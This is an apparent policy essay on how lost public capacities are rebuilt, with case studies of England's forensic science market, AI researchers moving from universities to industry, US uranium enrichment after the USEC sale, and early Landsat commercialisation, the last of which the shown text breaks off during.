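In 2019, the Lords committee's report *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* warned that there was no discernible strategy for evidence from phones and computers. It asked for statutory powers for the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets and enforces quality standards. The committee also wanted a national institute to direct research, according to a summary by the UK Parliament. The regulator got statutory powers, but the institute was never set up and nobody took charge of the market.

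That market was already in trouble. Key Forensic Services went into administration in 2018, and a new owner rescued it. Cellmark, another of the main suppliers, ran into financial distress in 2024 after its costs outgrew what the police paid. Police chiefs estimated that a disorderly exit would cost taxpayers about £30 million, an estimate Pearse thought too low. Eurofins bought the company that August, after an investigation by the competition authority. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop says the Home Office has intervened in at least six major market and quality failures since 2017.

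On 17 February 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject in *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice*. By then Eurofins supplied more than 80 percent of the forensic work that police forces bought from outside. More than 20,000 digital devices were waiting for examination. The committee feared that the regulator might hesitate to punish a firm that the courts could not do without, and that the whole system would be at risk if the firm left. Ministers admitted that they knew little about the capacity, quality or cost of the work that police forces did themselves.

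This is the condition for hold-up, though the evidence that it has happened is mixed. Pearse estimated that the market for traditional forensic work had grown from £60–65 million in 2019 to £100–110 million, mainly because suppliers had negotiated higher prices. The increase could reflect a sole supplier using its power, but the earlier prices had helped to ruin Cellmark, so at least part of it was probably a correction of prices that had been too low.

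The rare skills have declined most. Gallop told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that England and Wales had about 40 fibre scientists ten or fifteen years ago and now have about four or five dedicated ones. Fibre analysis matters in a small number of cases, but sometimes no other method works. In the investigations of Stephen Lawrence's murder and the Pembrokeshire coastal path murders, scientists missed blood when they searched for it directly, and found it only because they were later looking for fibres under a microscope. Carole McCartney, a law professor, told the committee that in one recent miscarriage of justice, the experts who helped to overturn the conviction had to come from Germany.

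Marks and traces work, which includes fibres, glass, paint and gunshot residue, brings in about 4 percent of Eurofins' £90 million forensic turnover in Britain and 1 percent of Key's £18 million, less than £4 million a year in total. Morgan explained that laboratories used to support this work with surpluses from more profitable tests, but low prices have since removed those surpluses. Police forces across the country benefit from having a fibre scientist available, but each force pays only for the tests it orders and has little reason to pay to keep a scientist available for the others.

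Contracts have made this worse. Pearse described a recent £40 million tender in which bidders answered 18 questions, none of which let them show their skill in a particular discipline. Forensic ecology, which draws on soil, pollen and insects, was in effect judged on price alone. A firm would have gained no advantage by keeping an excellent ecologist instead of a cheap one. Hart and colleagues described this as a problem of incomplete contracts.

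### How much of the damage came from the closure

Ministers had a serious case for closing the service. It was losing £2 million a month, or £24 million a year, which is nearly a quarter of the value of today's whole external market. Police demand was falling and seemed likely to keep falling. Morgan, who called the old research laboratory a "jewel in the crown", also said the service's problems with sustainability and efficiency were well documented.

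Private provision also had a good record. Gallop, who began in the Home Office laboratories in 1974 and later ran a private laboratory that competed with the FSS, remembers the 2000s as the best time for forensic science. Competition lowered prices, cleared backlogs and brought in new methods, and private companies helped to solve the Lawrence case and several other old murders. Gallop blames the later decline on funding and governance rather than on the market. Her background gives her reason to think well of competition, but other witnesses also blame much of the decline on funding.

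Those good years are evidence that private laboratories can do excellent work alongside a public one, but the FSS was open throughout, so they don't show how the market would have fared without it. After the FSS closed, each time a private laboratory failed, the police had fewer laboratories to use, and the Home Office had none of its own to take over the work.

Cuts to police budgets did separate damage. Forensic science was a tiny part of police spending but a fairly large part of forces' external spending, which made it easy to cut. Forces ordered fewer tests and did more of them in-house. Crime scene examiners told McCartney that they saw little point in collecting some samples because their force would never pay to test them. A surviving FSS would have faced the same cuts from the same customers, and it might have needed an even larger subsidy or dropped its own specialists. The Lords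 committee attributes the loss of skills such as fibre analysis largely to changes in police practice that reduced demand. Gallop's rough dates fit this explanation, since they suggest that most of the fibre scientists were still working around the time of the closure.

The closure was the more direct cause of the break-up of the common evidence store, the loss of a public fallback and probably the end of the research laboratory, although a government could have closed the service and kept its research. The rare specialisms shrank and private suppliers failed more because of how little the police paid. The two causes reinforced each other, because in a poorly funded market with no public supplier, nobody was responsible for keeping unprofitable skills.

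Scotland offers an imperfect comparison. It kept a public forensic service, separate from the police investigators it works with, and Nic Daeid said that it has kept its expertise in fibres, paint and glass, as Northern Ireland apparently has too. But when the committee asked whether Scotland also spends more per person, she did not know. English spending is also hard to establish, and one researcher who sent freedom of information requests to all 43 police forces found it almost impossible to get an answer. Without those figures, nobody can say how much of Scotland's advantage comes from public ownership rather than spending.

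The harm to people is no easier to calculate. *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026) cites an analysis of 218 unsafe rulings that the Court of Appeal dealt with between 2010 and 2016. Forensic evidence made up about a third of the misleading evidence in those cases. The analysis shows how much good forensic science matters, but it does not measure the effect of the closure, because appeals in those years often concerned trials from before 2012.

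The government now plans to bring much of the work back under national control. The *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*, published on 21 April 2026, accepted a national forensic service inside a new National Police Service. According to Miller, it was less supportive of the strict separation from the police that the committee wanted, and largely did not address the proposal for an institute to protect rare skills in the meantime. The new service will not be fully in place until 2034, 22 years after the old one closed.

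Much of that delay comes from the timetable for reorganising the police, so rebuilding a laboratory takes less time than the delay suggests. Private firms in England and Wales still employ more than a thousand forensic scientists, Eurofins has paid for modern buildings there, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have experienced scientists too. For routine testing, the state could hire these people or contract with their employers. There is less time to preserve fibre analysis, because the four or five remaining specialists could train successors only if somebody pays for the training before they retire or take other work.

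## When the people who train researchers leave for industry

University professors train most AI researchers, and technology firms have been hiring both the professors and their students for more than a decade. Many American universities are private, so the state does not control them directly, but public money pays for much of their research, and public evaluators recruit from the people they train.

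### The delay in a training route

The median North American computing department awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenured or tenure-track professor in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's annual survey. Suppose a professor with this output leaves for a company, and a doctorate takes six years. If colleagues take over the current students, the university awards as many doctorates as before until the end of the sixth year, when the students the professor would have admitted just after leaving would have finished.

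| What happens after the departure | Doctorates lost within ten years |
|---|---|
| Colleagues supervise the current students, and a successor admits new ones from the third year | 0.9 |
| Colleagues supervise the current students, but no successor arrives | 2.25 |
| The current students leave too, and no successor arrives | 4.5 |

In the first case, the university misses two yearly intakes of 0.45 students each. In the second, it misses five intakes that would have graduated within the decade, and it keeps losing 0.45 doctorates a year after the decade ends.

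A university can usually hire a successor faster than it could train one. But according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 34 percent of the assistant professors hired in 2025 came from other universities, and each of those hires may have left a vacancy there. Adding a professor to the national total takes much longer. Someone who starts a six-year doctorate and then spends, say, two years as a postdoctoral researcher admits a first student as a professor in year nine, and that student graduates at the end of year 14.

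One departure therefore does little harm if the university replaces the professor quickly. It matters more in a small group, and most AI groups were small when firms began recruiting heavily. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found a median of six AI professors per university in their North American sample.

### What departures did to students

Gofman and Jin searched thousands of LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors who had moved wholly or partly into industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own, while 70 of the 211 kept a university post. Only one moved in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. The true numbers are probably higher, since a check at four universities suggested that the search had found about 71 percent of AI professors.

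To see whether students were harmed, they counted the AI companies founded by people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. They compared each university with itself over time and controlled for the ranking of its computer science department. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI companies. Early funding for graduates' AI companies was also 20 percent, or $1.66 million, lower.

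Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin explain that students already enrolled could learn something from the professor before the departure, while later students could not. The average founder started a company 2.4 years after graduating, so the damage appeared roughly six to eight years after the departure.

The study also tested other explanations. Universities that lost professors did not attract fewer doctoral students with prestigious fellowships, so the best applicants had apparently not gone elsewhere. Graduates of these universities founded as many other software companies as before, which makes a general decline there unlikely. The study is still observational, and the number of start-ups only indirectly measures how many capable researchers a university trains. But the effect was strongest among graduates with master's degrees and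 doctorates, and when the departing professors worked on deep learning. AI evaluation teams most need people with these degrees and this expertise.

### Firms now recruit earlier

The number of AI professors leaving for industry fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019, according to the AI Index (2021), which used an updated version of Gofman and Jin's data. More recent figures cover computing as a whole. The Computing Research Association counted 267 faculty members who left their departments in 2025, of whom 105 retired, 101 moved to another university and only 20 took non-academic jobs. AI specialists may be leaving faster than their colleagues, but these figures do not suggest a mass departure of professors.

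The larger change has been among newly trained researchers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Ahmed said in an article reposted by beSpacific as *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution* that many academics had given up lines of research because they lacked the computers or engineers to compete.

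Industry's share of new AI PhDs peaked at 77 percent in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a commentary on the latest AI Index. By 2024 it was 62.75 percent in Stanford HAI's figures for the United States and Canada. The number of new AI PhDs grew by 22 percent over those two years, so the number entering industry hardly changed, and Stanford HAI reports that all the growth went to academia. The decline in industry's share may have been brief. The Computing Research Association found that industry's share of all computing PhDs fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, but rose to 61.4 percent in 2025.

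Governments have hired less than 5 percent of new AI PhDs each year since at least 2010. In 2025, 44 of the 1,515 new American computing PhDs whose jobs were known went into government. A public evaluation team will therefore have to recruit many of its experienced staff from universities or companies.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows the careers of 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who completed a doctorate in 2005, 26 percent were on the tenure track three years later and 5 percent worked for one of six large technology firms. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15 and 11 percent.

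Miserocchi and colleagues used submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, to find out how much of this came from firms seeking out talent. ICLR publishes its referees' ratings of both accepted and rejected papers, and decisions on borderline papers depend a good deal on luck. When another conference, NeurIPS, had papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60 percent of those the first had accepted. The economists therefore compared first-time authors whose papers ICLR accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected despite similar ratings. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms three years later by 9.4 percentage points.

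That lasting effect occurred mainly among men. Women whose papers were accepted were about 7 percentage points more likely to get a tenure-track job one to two years after the conference. But the overall result suggests that firms often identify promising researchers before those researchers have trained anyone.

### What the public loses when researchers move

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. These academics include doctoral students who have published a paper, which means many of the departures are graduates taking a first job rather than professors leaving.

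Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 64 percent fewer papers a year than they would have if they had followed the path of colleagues who changed universities, and they obtained about six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six large firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,050 a year, and papers in other areas of computer science by nearly 2,000. They treat this estimate with caution because researchers may publish unusually often just before they move, which would exaggerate the later fall.

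Evidence conflicts on the quality of the papers that researchers still publish after moving to industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues report in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to the six firms became more likely to write highly cited papers in AI but less likely to do so in other areas. The studies use different measures and different groups of firms, so both could be right.

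In an earlier version of their work, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki and colleagues found that industry researchers received twice as many citations on average as academics. But firms may have hired people who were already successful, so a simple comparison of the two sectors would not show the effect of moving to industry. The paper proposed comparing each researcher's work before and after the move with that of peers who stayed in academia.

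### Uber and Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre

In February 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with Uber on mapping and self-driving vehicles. Some of the joint research was planned for the university's National Robotics Engineering Center in Pittsburgh, which did contract research for the US government and other clients. Uber then hired about 40 of the centre's staff. According to Fortune (2015), they included six principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects. Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* reported that the centre's director, Tony Stentz, also left.

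The loss of senior people did more damage than would be expected from the headcount. The Robot Report wrote that the centre had $13 million in contracts, plus federal grants, without enough senior staff to oversee them. A year after the partnership was announced, it had produced no joint projects, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Uber did give the university $5.5 million for a professorship and graduate research.

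By then the centre had begun to recover. Fontaine reported in *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'* that the centre had hired ten people in six months and employed about 100, compared with about 140 before Uber arrived. It had won four federal contracts worth $11 million over three years, and university officials said it had not abandoned any research. Income was slower to return. Fontaine put expected contracts for the year at $17–18 million, down from an earlier average of $25–27 million, while Fortune reported a fall from $27 million to $14 million.

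The centre regained about 70 percent of its staff and at least half its income within a year, so its loss was not irreversible. But it had advantages that a small government unit would lack. It belonged to a Robotics Institute with more than 500 faculty, researchers and technical staff, which responded to the departures and to growing demand by expanding its master's programmes by a third. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, also said that the university hired "a lot of superstars" from other research centres. Such hiring can help a famous university recover, but it takes researchers away from other institutions.

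### Whether researchers can come back

Researchers move in both directions between universities and firms. About 70 percent of the researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues followed were still in industry within five years of leaving academia, so a substantial minority were not. According to the Computing Research Association, computing departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, nearly three times the number of faculty who left for non-academic jobs. However, 15 of the 55 became teaching professors, and most of the others also took posts off the tenure track. People in such posts can relieve a shortage of teachers, but they usually supervise fewer doctoral students than tenure-track faculty do.

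Universities have trouble attracting people even when suitable candidates exist. Departments filled 78 percent of the assistant professorships they advertised in 2025. In 98 responses explaining why posts of any kind stayed empty, departments cited rejected offers 45 times and a lack of suitable candidates 21 times. Some people who rejected offers may have chosen another university, but this problem clearly differs from the one in fibre analysis, where hardly any specialists are left to hire.

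Much therefore depends on pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry earned 63 percent more than those who moved between universities. The difference was far greater among the best-paid 1 percent, who in 2021 earned about $1.9 million a year in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. That gap had grown fivefold since 2001.

Suppose a government wants to bring ten researchers back to public work by matching their industry pay. Among men, the average pay gap between industry and academia in 2011–2021 was $65,000, so ten average researchers would cost an extra $650,000 a year, and ten from the top 1 percent would cost an extra $15 million. Most rich countries could afford the first sum, but the second could exceed a small institute's budget. Both estimates are rough, because academic averages include poorly paid doctoral students and the data end in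 2021, before the latest boom in AI.

Defenders of the shift can also point out that firms train people, often with better equipment than universities have. Miserocchi and colleagues note that industry scientists contribute to more than 45 percent of papers at AI conferences. A country whose researchers move to its own companies keeps their skills, and may end up with more skilled people than its universities could have trained.

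This argument is strong for skills that companies need, but weaker for work that does not make money. MIT Sloan's description of the study by Ahmed and colleagues raised the same worry about research that serves the public but may not be profitable. A firm has good reason to train people to test its own models before release, but less reason to train people who will check its claims for a government, or to let them publish what they learned. England's private forensic laboratories similarly kept up DNA analysis while fibre analysis declined.

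### Cuts to American science

A government can also reduce the supply of researchers by cutting funding for their training. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computing research, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and in January 2026 gave the agency about $8.75 billion.

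But universities had to choose their 2025 doctoral students long before Congress settled the budget. Across 56 computer science departments and seven related units that report every year, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 percent in 2025, to 1,446. Applications to computing doctorates had grown, though, rising by 44 percent among domestic students and 88 percent among international students between 2022 and 2025.

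Nobody has yet established how much of the fall the funding cuts caused. Departments may have admitted fewer students because they feared losing grants, and some of those admitted may have been unable or unwilling to come. More than half of the computer science doctoral students in the survey are from abroad, and the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* names visa and immigration problems as a likely reason for declining enrolment in computing more generally. Even after the fall, the number of new doctoral students was 18 percent higher than in 2020.

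Evidence on young scientists' plans comes mainly from biomedicine. In March 2025, economists asked 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers about their career plans and how they had felt about them six months earlier, before the new administration's measures. The share who expected to stay in academia had fallen, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Respondents may have misremembered their earlier views, and the result may not apply to AI researchers, who have better-paid alternatives than biologists. The trend away from universities also began well before these measures. Nearly 70 percent of new American PhDs in all subjects were already leaving higher education, compared with fewer than half some decades ago, according to The Hechinger Report.

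The fall in admissions could reduce the future supply of researchers far more than the departure of professors. A 15 percent drop means about 255 fewer new students than in 2024. If all of them would have finished their doctorates, the loss is the same as if 280 professors left and were replaced within two years.

The Computing Research Association expects the lower admissions to reduce the number of computer science doctorates these departments award only in the early 2030s. The departments awarded a record 1,351 in 2025, mostly to students who had started around 2020. If universities restored the lost places in 2027, the additional students would graduate in about 2033.

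## When the only private supplier stops: US uranium enrichment

The United States sold its uranium enrichment business to investors in 1998, and the company became the only supplier of the enriched uranium the government needed to maintain its nuclear weapons. When it stopped production in 2013, nobody else could legally take over the work. A British government that wants routine forensic testing back can hire scientists from private laboratories, and universities can hire researchers from technology firms, but the United States had no such alternative for enrichment.

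Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that splits readily in a reactor. Enrichment raises this share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations, and to about 90 percent or more for weapons and naval reactors. Companies sell enrichment by the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium.

### From public corporation to private company

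From the 1940s, the federal government enriched uranium in its own plants by forcing uranium gas through a long series of filters, a process called gaseous diffusion. It stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, and the plants came to supply mainly nuclear power stations. Representative Richard Burr recalled at a House Committee on Commerce hearing that, by the early 1990s, Congress saw no reason for the government to control a business that sold only to private customers (*Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, 2000).

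In 1992 Congress set up a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to run the plants at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. Congress authorised its sale in 1996, and the government sold the whole company on the stock market on 28 July 1998. The sale brought in nearly $1.9 billion, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). About $1.4 billion came from the shares, and USEC borrowed the other $500 million and paid it to the government. The government also kept about $1.2 billion of the corporation's cash. A later note to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995) puts the proceeds about $800 million above the estimate.

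The government kept ownership of the plants, which it leased to USEC for a nominal rent, and nearly all the liability for cleaning up past pollution. USEC received about 73 million pounds of natural uranium, cheap electricity and contracts with 64 power companies. It also got the sole commercial rights to AVLIS, a laser enrichment process on which the Department of Energy had spent more than $1.7 billion.

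The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers until 1997, had argued against the sale inside the administration. In June 1998 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the managers' duty to maximise the company's value was "likely to conflict with national security". He repeated the warning to Congress in April 2000, nearly two years after the sale, and said that the sale had carried large risks and almost no benefits. In his view USEC had already become more efficient as a government corporation. Its competitors all had substantial public ownership, so the usual argument that private competition improves a company did not apply.

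### Profit and public duties

Stiglitz worried mainly about a 1993 agreement with Russia, under which the United States would buy fuel for power stations over 20 years. Russia would make the fuel by diluting 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. USEC bought the fuel on the US government's behalf and resold it.

As a private company, USEC had a reason to buy as little Russian fuel as possible. The union at its plants told the House Committee on Commerce that USEC paid about $88 per SWU for the fuel but could enrich more uranium itself for about $60 outside the summer months. The company put its lost profit at about $100 million a year. Private ownership was not the only cause of this conflict, since Stiglitz testified that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of more uranium, and kept the matter secret, while the government still owned it. A public corporation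 ordered to behave like a business can develop the same interests as a private one, but a government can change those orders without buying out shareholders.

In 1999 USEC considered giving up its role as buyer of Russian uranium unless the government paid it $200 million. Falling prices had reduced its profits, although GAO found that it was not losing money on the purchases. This looks like an attempted hold-up, but it failed. The Department of Energy doubted that USEC needed the money, the government approached other companies, and USEC decided in December that leaving would cost it more than staying.

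The conflict over the American plants was harder to settle. By 2000, Russian fuel made up more than half of USEC's sales, so the company had to spread its fixed costs over much less of its own production. By the union's figures, its average production cost rose from $78.50 per SWU in 1995 to $97 in 2000, while new contracts brought in only $80 to $83. The government wanted USEC to buy the Russian fuel and keep both plants open, but the company could not do both at a profit for long. In May 1998, the two members of Congress who represented the plants' districts had proposed that the government buy some of the Russian fuel and keep it off the market. USEC's managers rejected the idea because they thought Congress would never pay for it.

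### How enrichment ended

USEC's managers expected AVLIS to make the company competitive and to enter commercial use in 2005. Two groups of companies that had bid for USEC doubted the technology, and one board member recalled people in the industry joking that it would never arrive. According to the union, which obtained transcripts of the meetings, the board did not seek an independent review. The board approved the share sale by three votes to one. USEC suspended work on AVLIS in June 1999, less than a year after the sale, having spent more than $100 million on the technology.

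The company later turned to centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. They use about 90 percent less electricity than gaseous diffusion, according to Wald's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, and European companies already relied on them. The Department of Energy had developed a large centrifuge in the 1980s and built halls for more than 11,000 of them at Piketon, Ohio, but then abandoned the project. USEC took up the design in 2002 but still had no commercial centrifuge plant when it stopped enriching uranium at Paducah, its last working plant, in May 2013. It went bankrupt in 2014 and became Centrus Energy.

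The European company Urenco still had an enrichment plant in New Mexico, which now meets about a third of the needs of American nuclear power stations. But the agreements under which foreign partners supply nuclear material and equipment to the United States generally forbid military use, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018). The government can therefore use enriched uranium for military purposes only if the uranium, technology and equipment are all free of such restrictions, which in practice means they must be American.

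The rule also applies to individual components. Centrus now runs 16 centrifuges in a government-owned building at Piketon, but the military cannot use the uranium they enrich because the centrifuges contain carbon fibre with similar restrictions.

### What rebuilding costs

The first military need is for tritium, a radioactive gas that increases the power of nuclear weapons. About 5.5 percent of it decays each year, so the government has to keep making more in reactors that run on unrestricted uranium. In 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) expected its supply of this fuel to last through 2027. It then planned to spend about $1.1 billion to extend the supply, partly by diluting highly enriched uranium.

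GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) found that the fuel for making tritium will probably last until the early 2040s, and that the Navy has enough uranium until the 2050s, so the loss of enrichment has done little military harm so far. The government can wait because earlier governments made far more highly enriched uranium than the weapons programme turned out to need, whereas most other public capacities leave no stock to draw on when they are lost.

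NNSA plans three enrichment efforts. A commercial operator will install one or two groups of 120 large centrifuges at Piketon and begin limited production in 2030. BWXT, a nuclear services company, has a $1.5 billion contract for a pilot plant in Tennessee, which will use a smaller centrifuge that has so far worked only in laboratory tests. A much larger plant, which would do most of the enrichment, is due to reach the required output in the 2050s, about 40 years after Paducah stopped. The United States has chosen part of that delay, which its uranium stocks allow, so the 40 years do not show how fast it could rebuild in an emergency.

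Skills and suppliers have also disappeared. NNSA officials told GAO that the government's knowledge of how to manage enrichment had atrophied and that industry now knew more. NNSA plans to buy enrichment from companies instead of building federal plants, and it awarded the BWXT contract without competition. Only one American-owned manufacturer makes carbon fibre for the centrifuges' rotors. The government may therefore end up depending on a few suppliers again.

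The Department of Energy is also paying for new civilian enrichment plants. GAO gives these figures:

| Purpose | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Military enrichment through 2052 | $36.8 billion | NNSA's plan up to that year |
| Military enrichment through 2105 | About $140 billion | Construction, decades of operation and eventual dismantling |
| Fuel for existing power stations | $900 million | An award to Orano USA, part of a French company |
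| Fuel for advanced reactors | $1.8 billion | Awards of $900 million each to Centrus and General Matter |

The $140 billion estimate and the $1.9 billion sale price measure different things, so their ratio of more than 70 to 1 does not show how much the government lost on the sale. The estimate covers about 80 years, or roughly $1.75 billion a year, and a public owner would also have had to pay operating costs. It is also preliminary. NNSA based it on the most expensive option, and GAO did not assess its reliability.

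The sale price is misleading too. Some of it paid for natural uranium that the government had given USEC, and the government also gave up the corporation's future profits. Above all, the buyers in 1998 did not get a plant that could run until 2105, because the diffusion technology was nearly 50 years old and any owner would have had to replace it. The real cost of the sale is the difference between what the government will spend now and what it would have spent if it had kept USEC and modernised it. Calculating that would require knowing what a public corporation would have built, and when.

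The civilian awards are an even worse measure of what the sale cost. Advanced reactors need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which does not yet have a commercial market in the United States. The award for ordinary fuel is meant to partly replace Russian imports, which were banned in 2024, though the ban would matter less if the country had kept a larger enrichment industry. The Department of Energy has not documented any analysis of whether the awards are large enough to succeed. Half of the $1.8 billion goes to Centrus, formerly USEC.

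### The conditions attached to the sale

Congress had tried to protect domestic enrichment. *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2014), the law as printed in the U.S. Code, required officials to sell USEC in a way that provided for its long-term viability, kept its plants operating and maintained a reliable domestic source of enrichment. They were to seek the highest price only as far as these aims allowed. But this duty fell on the officials who arranged the sale. They had to judge beforehand that the company would survive, which could not ensure that it did.

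In a separate agreement with the Treasury, USEC promised to keep both plants open until January 2005. The agreement released it if, among other events, world demand for enrichment fell below 28 million SWU a year, the average price in its long-term contracts fell below $80, or its credit rating fell below investment grade. The union warned before the sale that these exceptions were loopholes. Rating agencies downgraded USEC in February 2000, and in June it announced it would stop enrichment at Portsmouth the following year, three and a half years before the promise was due to expire.

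The union accused USEC of engineering the downgrade. On 3 February 2000 the company announced plans to buy back 20 million of its shares despite poor earnings prospects, and Standard & Poor's cut its rating the next day. An analyst at Morgan Stanley, which had led the share sale, wrote the same day that a downgrade would allow USEC to close a plant and save $100 million a year. The note came after the buyback announcement, so it shows that the advantage was obvious but doesn't prove that USEC acted for that reason. USEC might soon have been free to close a plant anyway, because another exception covered low profit margins and its most profitable contracts were due to expire between 2001 and 2003. The exceptions released USEC under the same conditions that would make it want to close a plant.

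The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could in theory have withdrawn USEC's certificate, because the law barred it from certifying the plants if doing so would harm the reliability of domestic enrichment. It reviewed USEC's finances after the downgrade, but its chairman concluded in September 2000 that withdrawing the certificate would itself harm domestic enrichment. The House of Lords committee later feared that England's forensic regulator would face the same difficulty with Eurofins.

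President Clinton had also created the Enrichment Oversight Committee, two months before the sale. His order required about a dozen agencies to meet at least quarterly, collect information on USEC's costs and plans, and establish procedures for replacing the company in the Russian agreement. GAO found in 2000 that the committee met only when it needed to, had no minutes and had still not established those procedures. An official of the National Security Council, which chaired the committee, said a contingency plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign. The Department of Energy replied that GAO had focused too narrowly on procedure and that the committee would have had more than a year to find a replacement.

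A more diligent committee would probably not have saved Paducah. It could monitor the company and coordinate policy, but the order gave it no money to subsidise a plant and no power to keep one open. The order also required a plan for replacing USEC as the buyer of Russian uranium, which other companies could do, but not for replacing American enrichment.

Other safeguards dealt with different risks. For three years after the sale, no investor could own more than 10 percent of USEC, which guarded against a takeover but not against failure. In 1995 GAO had advised officials to consider a clawback, which would have returned money to the government if the company had sold for too little. The Department of Energy took a more direct step in October 2000, when it announced that it would spend $630 million, part of it to keep Portsmouth ready to restart for five years. The total equaled a third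 of the sale proceeds, and the plant was already obsolete. A better contract could have removed the loopholes, but it could not have made a bankrupt company build a modern plant.

### Old plants and a weak market

The diffusion plants might well have closed under any owner. GAO attributes the end of enrichment at Paducah to high production costs and a fall in world demand. Electricity made up nearly 60 percent of USEC's production costs, and its competitors' centrifuges used far less. The government had signed the Russian agreement five years before the sale, and had also abandoned centrifuges and backed AVLIS. In 1996, when USEC was still government-owned, its board discussed the possibility of shutting down plants.

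Keeping a diffusion plant open only for the military would also have made little sense. NNSA expects to need about 1.7 million SWU a year by the 2050s, while the two plants produced 13.6 million a year before the Russian fuel arrived. Such plants become expensive when they run well below capacity, as USEC found when its average costs rose in the late 1990s.

This explains why gaseous diffusion ended, but not why nothing American replaced it. Urenco and the French state-owned company Orano sold into the same world market and survived. Wald uses their example to argue that governments should not leave enrichment to private companies. The comparison is only weak evidence for that view, because Urenco already had better technology and might have done well under private owners too.

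A 1994 study for USEC found that an AVLIS plant would take at least 12 years, and usually 16 to 18, to recover its costs, and that a centrifuge plant would also lose a lot of money at first. Few shareholders would wait that long. A public corporation would have had a clear advantage, because a government that needed enrichment for its weapons could have paid for a small plant even if the plant never made a profit.

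The government's later conduct gives little reason to think it would have done so. The Department of Energy did not support the large centrifuge between 1998 and 2012. It then paid for a demonstration at Piketon, where 120 machines had reliability problems. It ended the funding in September 2015 because it had the data it wanted. By then Paducah had been closed for more than two years, and officials knew the military would need a new source. The demonstration plant was gone by 2018. In 2019 the department hired Centrus to install 16 centrifuges at the same site, and by June 2026 that work had cost about $475 million.

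## Records that were priced out of use or never made: Landsat

The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972, and from 1985 a private company ran them. Many researchers could not afford the images it sold, and it left many places unphotographed because no customer had ordered images of them. A later government made the existing images free and found millions that its own archive lacked in foreign archives. It could not replace images that were never taken, because nobody can now photograph a forest as it stood in 1987. A government that has lost its enrichment plants, by contrast, can build new ones, however long that takes.

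### From public programme to EOSAT and back

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) kept the images. For most of the 1970s the USGS charged only for copying them, about $200 for a digital tape. In 1979 President Carter decided to move Landsat to NOAA, the agency that runs America's weather satellites, as a step towards private operation. The White House budget office then ordered that sales cover operating costs, and in 1981 the price of a digital image rose to $650.

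The Reagan administration wanted to privatise the weather satellites as well. Congress refused, but it accepted the transfer of Landsat, partly because the programme's supporters feared the administration would otherwise cancel it, according to the space policy researcher Ray Williamson in *The Landsat Legacy* (1997). Congress passed a commercialisation law in 1984, and the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT), a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft, took over the following year. The government promised EOSAT $250 million towards two new satellites (Normand, 2021, *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*), but later agreed to support only one.

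*The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997) shows that NOAA was already charging $4,400 in 1985 for a digital image from Landsat's newer and sharper sensor. EOSAT, which people often blame for raising the price to that level, first charged $3,300 and returned to $4,400 in the 1990s. The government therefore made the steepest increases itself, partly to prepare customers for commercial prices.

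EOSAT's customers also could not share what they bought. In 1976 universities paid USGS $177,000 for more than 25,000 photographic images and 270 digital tapes, while in 1988 they paid $330,000 for about 400 images and 380 tapes. Draeger and colleagues accept that other factors may have affected demand, but have little doubt that the higher prices limited academic use. Congress tried to protect access by requiring EOSAT to offer its basic images to every buyer on the same terms. That rule made it hard to give universities a discount, although EOSAT did offer them a small selection of images for a nominal fee.

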